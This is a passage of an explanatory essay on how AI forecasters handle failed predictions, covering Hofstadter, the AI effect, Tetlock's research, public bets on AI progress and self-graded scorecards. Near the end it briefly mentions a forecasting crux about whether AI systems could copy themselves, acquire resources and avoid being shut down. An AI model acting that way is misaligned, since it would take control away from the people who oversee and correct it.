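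The 30% figure supports the prediction that AI would change the economy more slowly than its makers promised, but not the prediction that coding tools would stop improving, because the same study found that each new generation of tools let developers do more. The bottleneck may not last either, since the researchers expect better AI to relieve it.

### Hofstadter and the chess players

Hofstadter was right about the Winograd challenge, but he had earlier been wrong in the opposite direction. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that programs might come to beat everyone at chess, but only if they were generally intelligent. Such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

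IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in February 1996 and a match against him the following year. It examined up to about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing except play chess. After the 1996 game, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as people can fly without flapping their wings.

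That was correct as a judgment about Deep Blue. Hofstadter also openly stated his earlier belief and said he no longer held it. Kocijan and colleagues take a similar view of chess, checkers and Go, and point out that most people play these games badly and are no less intelligent for it.

Hofstadter's reply, however, also gives us a reason to doubt his judgment. He had been confident that chess needed general intelligence, and it didn't. This suggests that chess is less special than it looked, but also that he was not very good at telling which tasks need general intelligence. He should therefore have been less sure about the next one.

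A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much less we should trust a judge after repeated mistakes. If we start with no idea how reliable the judge is, and the judge is wrong the first *k* times, the chance that the judge will be right next time is 1 ÷ (*k* + 2). That is one in three after one miss and one in six after four. After four misses, the judge's claim that machines can't do a task because it takes real thought shouldn't worry anyone building a machine to do it.

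The defense becomes an evasion when a person uses it repeatedly without ever accepting this consequence. Each time a machine succeeds at a task, they say that the task was just easier than people supposed and that real intelligence must lie in some other task.

In 2022 Hofstadter was still publishing examples of nonsense from GPT-3, which had given him a date when asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time. He could have gone on doing this for the rest of his life, but in an interview in mid-2023 he said that some of his deepest beliefs were collapsing. He had expected machines that rivaled people to be hundreds of years away, and now thought that they might soon overtake us, which terrified him. He counted Kasparov's defeat among the supposedly unreachable goals that computers had reached one after another. Even so, that July he published an essay complaining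 about GPT-4's imitation of his prose.

He had explained away the chess result for a quarter of a century, which was fair because Deep Blue really was narrow. He changed his mind because AI's successes kept accumulating. A sceptic doesn't have to accept every success as a step toward general intelligence, but should be able to say how many successes, and of what kinds, they could not explain away.

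### The AI effect

Hofstadter knew about this trap when he wrote about chess. In the same book, he observed that once somebody programs a mental skill, people soon stop regarding it as an essential part of real thinking. He credited the idea to the computer scientist Larry Tesler and summarized it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Others call this habit the AI effect.

People sometimes stop treating a skill as a sign of intelligence once a machine masters it, and this can be reasonable. Before pocket calculators, skill at arithmetic was a mark of a clever person. When a cheap device became better at it than anyone, people reasonably concluded that arithmetic takes less intelligence than they had thought. A less defensible reason is that people may not like having machines as rivals, and so change the definition of what makes humans special.

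The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for the second of these in five studies with 5,111 participants. Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* that they listed 20 human attributes. Ten were shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as holding beliefs, having a sense of humor and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division, with respondents rating humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but by a small margin on the first ten and a large one on the rest.

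In the main experiment, about half of the roughly 800 participants read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the others read one about trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. The people who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes. Later experiments tested other explanations, including that participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effect also appeared when people learned only that AI was improving, without reading an article.

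The researchers had also predicted that people who read about AI would rate logic, language and the other shared attributes as less essential, but this didn't happen. That makes the studies harder to cite against sceptics, who are usually accused of downgrading a skill once a machine has it. Participants rated love as more essential, so logic fell only by comparison. The accusation therefore has some basis, but less than the name "AI effect" suggests.

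The question was also about what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence or AI progress. A person can think that love matters more than logic and still believe that machines are getting better at logic. The participants were members of the public reacting to a short article, and they had no forecast to defend. These studies didn't test whether experts who have predicted a stall behave the same way.

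Santoro and Monin ran their studies before ChatGPT came out. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they wonder whether people who now use such systems routinely still feel threatened, and they expect AI to acquire more of the attributes that people consider distinctively human. A sense of humor may be one of the first. Anyone who thinks that a machine with a real sense of humor would be intelligent should say so now and specify which jokes would count as evidence.

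## What of replies that reject the scoring itself?

Forecasters and their defenders sometimes reply to a failed forecast without disputing what happened. They may say that nobody can predict AI, that the forecast was the right mistake to make, that the forecaster never made the forecast, or that the optimists' forecasts were worse. Any of these can be true, but the forecaster was still wrong unless they never made the forecast.

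### Nobody could have known

Tetlock's 1998 paper found that specialists whose forecasts had failed became more dismissive of political forecasting once they knew the result. Some extra doubt is reasonable, because a bad miss is evidence that the subject is harder to predict than it looked, but the same doubt applies to the forecasts they had already made.

The economist John Cochrane makes a good case that some systems can't be forecast. In 2011, the online magazine Cato Unbound published an essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner on experts' poor forecasting record, and Cochrane replied there with *In Defense of the Hedgehogs*. He argued that if anyone could tell the stock market would rise tomorrow, people would buy today until it had already risen, so a market that works well is unpredictable. Bank runs are unpredictable too, because depositors who knew one was coming tomorrow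 would take their money out today. Cochrane concluded that economists can fail to forecast a crash without being incompetent.

This argument applies well to AI share prices. If investors had had good reason to expect a crash by mid-2026, they would have sold earlier, so nobody should fault an analyst for not knowing the date. But the argument doesn't help Zitron, because he named a date.

It applies less well to what models can do. A share price can jump today because people expect it to rise tomorrow, but expectations of progress don't directly make a model better at mathematics, although they do help to pay for the chips. Progress has also been fairly regular. Extending METR's trend in task length would have produced much better forecasts than predicting a stall, just as simple extrapolation beat Tetlock's experts.

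Gardner and Tetlock had already conceded that prediction has limits. Their opening essay for Cato Unbound, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), notes that even weather forecasters, who are unusually well calibrated, do no better than a coin flip beyond a week. But people still need probabilities. Nobody knows when the next big earthquake will hit Tokyo, yet an engineer deciding how strong to make a skyscraper there has to know roughly how likely one is. Cochrane advised people to stop planning around a single forecast and insure against the worst outcomes, and he agreed that this requires probabilities too.

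A person who thinks AI is unpredictable should give moderate probabilities, so a confident forecaster who later says "nobody could have known" is partly admitting that she was overconfident. Suppose she gave a 90% chance of a stall within two years, and it didn't come. Her squared error is 0.81. If the odds were even, she should have said 50%, and her squared error would have been 0.25 whatever happened. Unpredictability therefore excuses 0.25 of her error, and the other 0.56 comes from her overconfidence.

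Nor does unpredictability explain why someone's misses all fall on the same side. A person guessing at random should sometimes expect too much progress and sometimes too little. Five independent guesses would all come out too low only one time in 32. (Real forecasts are seldom independent, since one surprise can spoil several of them.)

The reply that AI's future is unknowable is fair if the forecaster showed the same doubt beforehand. Marcus did when he put his near-forecast of a stall for 2025 in his low-confidence group. Zitron often sounded certain. Luu quotes him as surprised that it wasn't a financial crime to say one of OpenAI's forecasts out loud, and notes that OpenAI has met that forecast so far. Someone who believes the future of AI is unknowable has no reason to be so shocked by another person's guess.

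### Forecasts with an "if"

Cochrane also argued that Tetlock had tested the wrong skill. Economists spend most of their time on conditional forecasts, such as how much money a tax increase would raise, and Cochrane thought hedgehogs did these better because they stick to a few sound principles. His example was Milton Friedman, who said in 1968 that continued inflation would not lower unemployment and would also lead to stagnation. Friedman was right, though he didn't publish a quarterly inflation forecast.

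An AI sceptic could take the same position and say, "I can't say when, but if companies rely on scaling alone, they'll get stuck." Zitron moved towards this position when he said it would be more useful to describe the conditions under which the bubble would pop than to give a date.

In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, Gardner and Tetlock answered that such forecasts are hard to score because governments seldom adopt a policy exactly as the forecaster meant it. They also doubted that hedgehogs would do better, because people judge chains of events badly. For example, people often think a dam collapse that drowns many Californians is more likely than a mass drowning in California from any cause, which can't be true because the second includes the first. Still, they thought Cochrane's idea deserved a test.

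In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs*, the economist Robin Hanson explained how to run such a test. Researchers collect conditional forecasts, wait, and score only the ones whose conditions came true. If one condition in four comes true, they need four times as many forecasts to get the same number of scores. Hanson asked whether Cochrane would volunteer.

The wording of the condition matters a great deal in forecasts about AI. The condition "if companies rely on scaling alone" may never be met, because companies have no reason to give up their other methods. A better forecast would be "if a company trains a model with ten times GPT-4's computing power and no reasoning training, the model will be no better than GPT-4". GPT-4.5 roughly met that condition, and it was somewhat better than GPT-4.

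### The right mistake

Tetlock heard the "right mistake" reply about Iraq. In the AI version, the forecaster concedes that the stall didn't come but says that believing the hype would have been a worse mistake. This can justify a decision made on the forecast, but not the probability the forecaster gave to a stall.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey drew this distinction in reply to Richard Rudner, who had claimed that scientists can't avoid value judgments because the evidence they need before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we ask for more evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is safe than that a batch of roller-skate bearings is sound. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that the scientist's job is to say how probable the hypothesis is. The same probability that the vaccine is safe might be high enough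 to justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children. How bad a mistake would be matters when somebody decides how to use the vaccine, but it doesn't change the probability.

Here is how that works for a forecast of a stall. A power company is considering a new plant for a data center, and a translation agency is considering retraining its staff to work with AI. The figures are invented and show each project's profit or loss in millions of dollars:

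| Project | If AI keeps improving | If AI stalls | Average at a 20% chance of a stall | Average at an 80% chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | +20 | −100 | −4 | −76 |
| Retraining | +30 | −10 | +22 | −2 |

If the power company puts the chance of a stall at 20%, it should not build. If AI then keeps improving, the company will have missed a $20 million profit, but its managers can fairly say they made the right mistake. They could not fairly have said that a stall was coming, because they thought it unlikely.

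Suppose a commentator who also believes 20% says 80%, to be on the safe side. The power company would have stayed out anyway, so the exaggeration doesn't help it. The translation agency believes the commentator, cancels the retraining, and gives up an average gain of $22 million. An honest 20% would have served them both. Jeffrey made a similar point about scientific laws, which bear on so many different choices that no single estimate of the harm from being wrong applies to them all.

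The Iraq case shows how exaggerated certainty can affect decisions. *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and Gardner, discusses the 2002 estimate in which American intelligence agencies stated flatly that Iraq had weapons programs (passage reprinted in Econlib, 2015). The political scientist Robert Jervis judged that their conclusion was reasonable, though wrong, but that they should have been less certain of it. The book suggests that some members of Congress might not have supported the invasion if the agencies had put the probability at 60% or 70%.

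One Econlib reader objected that anyone who found such weapons intolerable would also have invaded if they were only 60% sure the weapons existed. That may be true, but another reader pointed out that a government with doubts could have waited for more information, as the United Nations weapons inspector Hans Blix had asked. A government that was already certain would have had no reason to wait. A company that sees a 20% chance of an AI stall can likewise delay part of an investment until it sees what the next models do.

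A sceptic can therefore use this reply if, at the time, they recommended caution because of the possible harm and were honest about the odds. "Don't put your whole pension into AI shares, because there's a one in five chance of a stall" is still good advice after two years of progress. The claim about harm also needs checking, since a programmer who believed that coding tools had peaked in 2024, and so never learned to use them, was harmed by that mistake.

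### "He never said that"

Luu read every major discussion of Zitron on two programmers' forums and many others elsewhere. The most common defense was that critics attack Zitron's style and never address his points, although other people in the same discussions had usually addressed them already. The next most common was to deny that he had made the claim being criticized. When someone mentioned that he had repeatedly said in 2024 and 2025 that language models couldn't improve further for fundamental reasons, his defenders answered that he had never said it.

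This is the easiest of the four replies to check, and here it fails. According to its description, Zitron's spring 2024 podcast episode *Are We at Peak AI* explains four "intractable problems" that are stopping language models in their tracks and are "all-but-impossible to overcome". The description presents these problems as fact, though a defender could say that it only asks whether generative AI has peaked.

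Zitron has put it more mildly elsewhere. In *Godot Isn't Making it*, an issue of his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he recalls that he had long hypothesized diminishing returns because of a shortage of training data and the limits of the transformer design. Diminishing returns still allow some progress, so someone who had read only that statement could honestly believe he had never forecast a halt. But a mild statement doesn't cancel a strong one, because otherwise a forecaster could make both and later quote whichever turned out better.

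Sometimes a writer is right to deny having made a prediction. In *How Does OpenAI Survive?* (2024), Zitron wrote that he was not saying OpenAI "will for sure collapse". A critic who lists OpenAI's certain collapse among his failed predictions is misquoting him, and Luu was right to leave a similar claim out of the audit.

The same article does contain a forecast, however. Zitron hypothesized that to survive for more than two years OpenAI would have to do several things:

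- raise more money than any startup in history, and keep doing so
- manage its difficult relationship with Microsoft
- make a breakthrough that cut the cost of its models "by a factor of thousands of percent"
- make another that gave them uses no AI researcher had even thought possible
- make those uses valuable enough to justify the enormous investment

More than two years have passed, and OpenAI is still in business without having met all of the conditions. It did raise a great deal of money, but no cost can fall by more than 100%, and it's hard to name a use that no researcher had thought of. Herbert Simon was already predicting in 1957 that a computer would prove an important new theorem. The forecast was therefore wrong, though Zitron had at least called it a hypothesis. Replying that he never said OpenAI would certainly collapse is a good defense against the charge that he claimed certainty,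 but it doesn't address the forecast's failure.

Questions are harder to judge because, strictly speaking, they assert nothing. Luu describes an interview in which the host said models had definitely improved over the past year and Zitron replied, "Have they?" Luu thinks listeners can tell what Zitron meant from everything else he says, which seems right. If someone who trusted the speaker would have come away expecting a stall, the speaker can't later claim they were only curious.

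Most of the denials Luu found came from Zitron's admirers, and Zitron isn't responsible for what strangers say on his behalf. A forecaster who sees supporters wrongly deny that he said something can still correct them.

### The optimists were worse

Other defenders of Zitron asked about the AI enthusiasts who had been wrong, and there are many. Ray Kurzweil's fans often say that 86% of his predictions came true, but Luu checked the same predictions and found that only 7% had. Luu answers that the futurists' errors don't make Zitron any less wrong.

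That settles whether Zitron's forecasts failed. Other people's records are still relevant to deciding whom to trust, because a reader has to choose among the forecasters who exist. But the comparison has to cover similar questions over the same period and include more than the least credible optimist. Todd found that most groups had underestimated AI, but forecasts for 2025 had mostly overestimated it, so a sceptic who says that the optimists were worse should specify which optimists and which forecasts.

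A forecaster who does better than a bad rival may still not be worth listening to. Suppose a sceptic gives an 80% chance of a stall by 2026, and an enthusiast gives a 90% chance of AGI by then. Neither happens. The sceptic's squared error is 0.64 and the enthusiast's is 0.81, so the enthusiast did worse. But someone who knew nothing and said 50% to both questions would have had a squared error of 0.25 on each, which gives readers a reason to ignore both forecasters.

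Other people's failures can also show that a question was hard. Gardner and Tetlock noted that *The Economist*'s preview of 2011 missed the Arab uprisings, the Japanese tsunami and the killing of Osama bin Laden. They didn't hold this against the magazine, because as far as they knew nobody else had predicted any of the three. A sceptic could say the same about an advance that surprised everyone. This argument doesn't work for a general forecast that AI would stop improving, since many people said they expected the improvement to continue.

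Some of Zitron's defenders attacked the scorer, Luu, instead of the scoring. Several people told Luu that Luu works for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, but this is false. If it had been true, readers would have had a good reason to check the audit more carefully, but it wouldn't have changed facts such as Gemini's 750 million users.

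## Do bets and public scorecards make forecasters admit misses?

Bets on AI have led several forecasters to admit misses, sometimes long before the deadline, because both sides had agreed beforehand what would count as a miss. Scorecards are less reliable when forecasters grade themselves. Even with a bet, people can dispute the judging or say afterwards that the terms measured the wrong thing.

### The fox with the lipstick

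When OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, it could draw a fox, an astronaut and some lipstick, but it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Scott Alexander, the blogger who told the story of the cautious doctor, expected a few months of research to fix this kind of mistake. He bet $100 against a commenter called Vitor, who thought the problem went to "the very heart of the issue" and that truly solving it was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with human-level intelligence.

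Alexander gives the terms of his bet with Vitor in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On June 1, 2025, the best image model would get five prompts, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and ten tries at each. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures showed the scene "correct in every particular". If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

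Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had scored three out of five. Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he leniently accepted one as a farmer mainly because "he's wearing a little hat". His readers protested. Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI then had his professional staff examine the pictures, and they passed only one prompt. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the farmer's basketball, which should have been red, was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

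It was the optimist who tried to count a near miss as a hit, but he couldn't do so for long because anyone could compare the pictures with the terms of the bet.

But even these terms left room for argument. Users of prediction markets had put a 62% chance on Chen passing a model by the end of 2023, and some were furious when he didn't. In a December 2024 post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a reader passed Imagen 3 on everything except the raven in the library. Alexander, judging the model's pictures from that month, also failed it on the fox because he couldn't see any lipstick.

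| When | Model | Score out of five | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, cut to 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 4 or 3 | A reader, and Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

The terms were also easier to meet than they sound. A model that draws a scene correctly only one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. In Surge AI's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, the farmer prompt passed with two good pictures out of ten. A model could therefore have won the bet for Alexander while usually getting the prompts wrong. This didn't matter in the end, because GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first attempt.

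Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms to suit the models, claimed victory, retracted the claim, apologized for it and claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. Alexander published the complaint in *Open Thread 390*, agreed that he had behaved badly and apologized. He had also misremembered the bet in his own favor. In 2025 he wrote that he and Vitor had agreed to let robots stand in for humans, but in 2022 he had described the robots as a demand that wasn't in the original bet.

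Gary Marcus, who had no money on the bet, objected to Alexander's conclusion. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, he granted that Alexander was "on strong grounds to say he won the specifics of his bet", but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. He also suspected that the five prompts, public for three years, were in the training data. Alexander answered that GPT-4o did just as well on new prompts of similar difficulty. But he had already reported that it failed a harder one, which added a newspaper and put the raven on the fox's shoulder.

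Marcus's objection is reasonable, and Surge AI had raised it well before the result by asking how well the bet measured image understanding. The objection can limit what Alexander may claim. It is a much weaker defense of Vitor, who had said the problem would need something close to human-level intelligence and had accepted these five prompts as a test of that.

### An economist who always won

The George Mason University economist Bryan Caplan bets against claims he considers overhyped. By April 2023, he had won all 23 of his bets that had come due, he told The Guardian (*This economist won every bet he made on the future*, 2023). When ChatGPT got a D on his labor economics midterm, he saw another chance to bet. He thought at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and he expected the same of AI.

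Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, took the other side. Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, published the terms in January 2023:

- By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, with one attempt at each.
- If it gets an A on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500, which Barnett paid in advance.
- Caplan does the marking, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may throw out an exam and replace it with an older one.

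The bet started going wrong after three months. Caplan had expected AI to earn a C in 2023, a B about three years later, and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029. But GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. That was an A, and it would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. "Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*.

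Caplan first suspected that his blog post about the exam had leaked into GPT-4's training data. This is a false-progress defense, and friends who knew the technology told him it was wrong. He then checked by giving GPT-4 the midterm from a new course with no earlier exams. It scored 74 out of 90, the best in the class, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. He told the Guardian that a leak was the only explanation he could think of that would have let him keep his original scepticism, and that he had rethought his view.

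Caplan could easily have given GPT-4 a lower grade, because he was marking essays on subjects he has strong opinions about. He took five marks off one answer for not being critical enough of universal basic income, and a reader accused him of docking points because GPT-4 didn't share his politics. Any bias would have favored his own side of the bet, but he still gave GPT-4 an A.

Caplan didn't concede the bet, however, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He was in effect admitting that AI would get an A on nine of his exams out of ten. If an AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, it will get at least five As out of six about 89% of the time. Barnett was hardly more confident in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. He had marked GPT-4's answers himself and also given them an A, but he wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 was good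 enough to win the bet.

So the bet stays formally open until 2029, although Caplan changed his mind in 2023. He kept his general rule about new technologies and called AI an exception to it. He also still held that even impressive inventions usually take much longer than people expect to have large economic effects, but he didn't use this separate claim to argue that he had been right about the exams.

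In April 2022, Barnett and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet people who expected AGI soon that AI wouldn't reach any of several milestones by 2026. One milestone was a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. When Barnett later reviewed the list item by item, he decided that it had been a really bad bet, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen that the predictions were poor. He conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the bet was due to end.

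The mathematician Daniel Litt also changed his mind. In March 2025 he mocked people who said AI would be better than everyone at everything, and the discussion led to a bet over whether AI could write a paper good enough for a prestigious mathematics journal. By August 2026 he had conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

The four sceptics who admitted that they were wrong had all chosen to bet. People who agree to written terms are probably already more willing than most to admit a mistake, so these cases can't show how much of the honesty came from the bet. They do show that money wasn't the main pressure. $500 is too little to change someone's view of technology, and Caplan had an unbroken public record to protect, which should have made him less willing to admit a mistake.

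### Marcus's two lists

Marcus has made more checkable commitments than most critics of AI. In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. Marcus offered him a bet, listing five things he predicted AI would not be able to do by then. Musk would win if AI managed three of them. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the stakes that June in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk didn't take the bet.

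The five tasks were to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Unlike Marcus's March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", the list had a date, a number and tasks that people could try.

Two and a half years later, Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out their bet, which covers ten tasks and has a panel of judges. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

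At those stakes, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if he is more than 91% sure of winning. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning the bet, which Marcus had made in 2024. The same forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would do at least three of the five tasks on Marcus's 2022 list before 2030, which would mean Marcus lost that earlier commitment.

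The difference lies in three of the added tasks, which only the best people in the world can do. AI can miss two tasks and still win for Brundage, but it can't miss all three of these. The panel won't rule until the bet ends, but this is roughly how the ten looked in late 2026:

| Task, in brief | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Unclear: models can answer questions about videos, but the jokes are harder to check |
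| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it | Probably met |
| Write short biographies without obvious inventions | Close, but models still make things up |
| Pick up a new video game within hours | Close: GPT-6 Astra mastered most of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar environments |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Close, with the same weakness as the biographies |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Open to dispute: AI writes programs this long, but seldom without bugs |
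| Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | Not met |
| Write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar | Not met |
| Make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | Open to dispute |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Met, on a fair reading |

The evidence is clearest for the last task. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. In October the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its agents had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

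Marcus could object that two theorems are too few, since the task says "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature". The length of the proofs weakens this objection. The classification alone is spread over hundreds of papers by about a hundred mathematicians, which makes it a fairly large sample of the literature, at least for one branch of algebra. Axiom's agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. This should count in the agents' favor, because an AI can't faithfully convert a proof that is wrong.

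People directed the agents, which he could also raise in his defense. But the terms require "little or no human involvement" only for the book, the screenplay and the discovery, and he could have added the same condition for proofs.

This would give AI two of the five tasks on the 2022 list, if the judges also accept the novel task. A third success, on the film or code task, would be enough to prove Marcus wrong. No robot has yet shown that it can reliably cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen.

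Brundage is in a harder position. His best hope among the three elite tasks is the discovery, because AI has now proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. But judges could argue at length over whether that counts as a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and a proof isn't obviously a discovery in science. Even if they decided it did, he would also need all seven ordinary tasks, including writing bug-free code, which most human programmers would fail to do.

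If Marcus wins in 2027, he will deserve credit for seeing how hard the whole list was. But his win won't show that AI progress stalled, because he would still win if AI could do seven of the ten tasks, including several it couldn't do in 2024. If he loses the older commitment, he can't fairly say that the tasks had nothing to do with general intelligence. He and Brundage wrote that the tasks came from essays in which Marcus had proposed criteria for AGI and for intelligence on a par with leading humans.

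### Winning on a technicality

Terms strict enough to settle a bet may no longer match what the two sides disagreed about. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, show how this happens. (This is a different Marcus, who bet against a crash.) Remmelt put up $5,000 against $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026, which is a sensible bet for anyone who thinks the chance is above one in six. They defined a crash as any two of these:

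- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's revenue from data centers is below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

With weeks to go, Remmelt has almost certainly lost. One of Zitron's critics cited revenue of $40 billion a year for Anthropic, a hundred times the limit. But the criteria don't cover share prices. AI shares could have fallen by two-thirds, which most people would have called a crash, without the companies' sales dropping anywhere near the limits. Remmelt would then have been right about the crash and still lost the money. Alexander explains in *Mantic Monday* that this happens often enough for users of prediction markets to have a rude word for the person who loses this way.

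Bettors can instead keep the terms close to the disagreement and let people judge the outcome, as Marcus and Brundage did. This postpones the argument until the bet is settled.

Bettors can agree in advance how to settle a close result, so that the loser can still say it was close but can't argue that it should count as a win. One bet is on whether AI will bring explosive growth to the US economy by the end of 2033, with the threshold set at about 15%. If the government's figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the two sides will wait for its third estimate for the same quarter and accept that.

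### Marking one's own work

Most forecasters have no one to bet against, so the best they can do is publish their predictions and grade them later. Marcus does this every year, and he grades himself generously, as Oliver Habryka has complained.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has been doing it for longer. On January 1, 2018, he posted a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. For many, he gave a year before which the event would not happen and a year by which it would. This format suits a sceptic because he can be wrong by expecting too little progress as well as too much.

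Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later decided that it had arrived in 2023, in the form of ChatGPT and other large language models. But large language models are deep learning, so an opponent might have said that the prediction had failed, or at least that it deserved only half credit. Brooks didn't hide anything, and anyone can look up the original wording and disagree with him, but he had no opponent to challenge his interpretation when he judged the prediction.

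The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of 69 forecasts, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. A scorecard with a third of its forecasts marked as misses deserves more trust than one with hardly any, because the misses show that the predictions were risky and that the grader was willing to mark them wrong.

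The success rate still depends on how one counts partial hits. It is 48% if they count as misses, 57% if they count as half, and 67% if they count as hits. The report also doesn't attach probabilities to its forecasts, so even an agreed rate would be hard to interpret. A 48% success rate would be good if the predictions were long shots, but poor if the forecaster had been 80% sure of each one.

One advantage of these scorecards over the bets is that they include everything on the list. Anyone who knew Caplan only from his AI bet would think he was a bad forecaster.

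### Eight weeks of argument

A bet makes people confront an outcome. Philip Tetlock has also helped test whether people change their minds when there is no outcome yet and they can only argue with each other. In a study first released in March 2024, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried that AI might destroy humanity and 11 who were not, most of them superforecasters.

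For eight weeks in the spring of 2023 the two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. They gave their probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at the beginning and again at the end:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

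The gap in percentage points shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its forecasts. The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. The two groups converged little in two months, although 22 people are too few to say how another group would have behaved.

The researchers found little sign that the disagreement came from ignorance of the other side's arguments or from different expectations about the next few years. The best question the participants could find for narrowing their disagreement was whether independent testers would discover, by 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap.

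Caplan's change of mind after two exams looks remarkably fast by comparison, but the questions were too different for this to be a fair test of bets against debates. GPT-4 could contradict Caplan's forecast within three months, while nothing that happened in eight weeks could have shown whether humanity would survive the century.

The two groups also largely agreed about how capable AI would become, which is what people who forecast a stall dispute. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, not far from the concerned group's 40%. They differed over how soon AI could do serious harm, so a bet on its capabilities wouldn't have settled anything between them.
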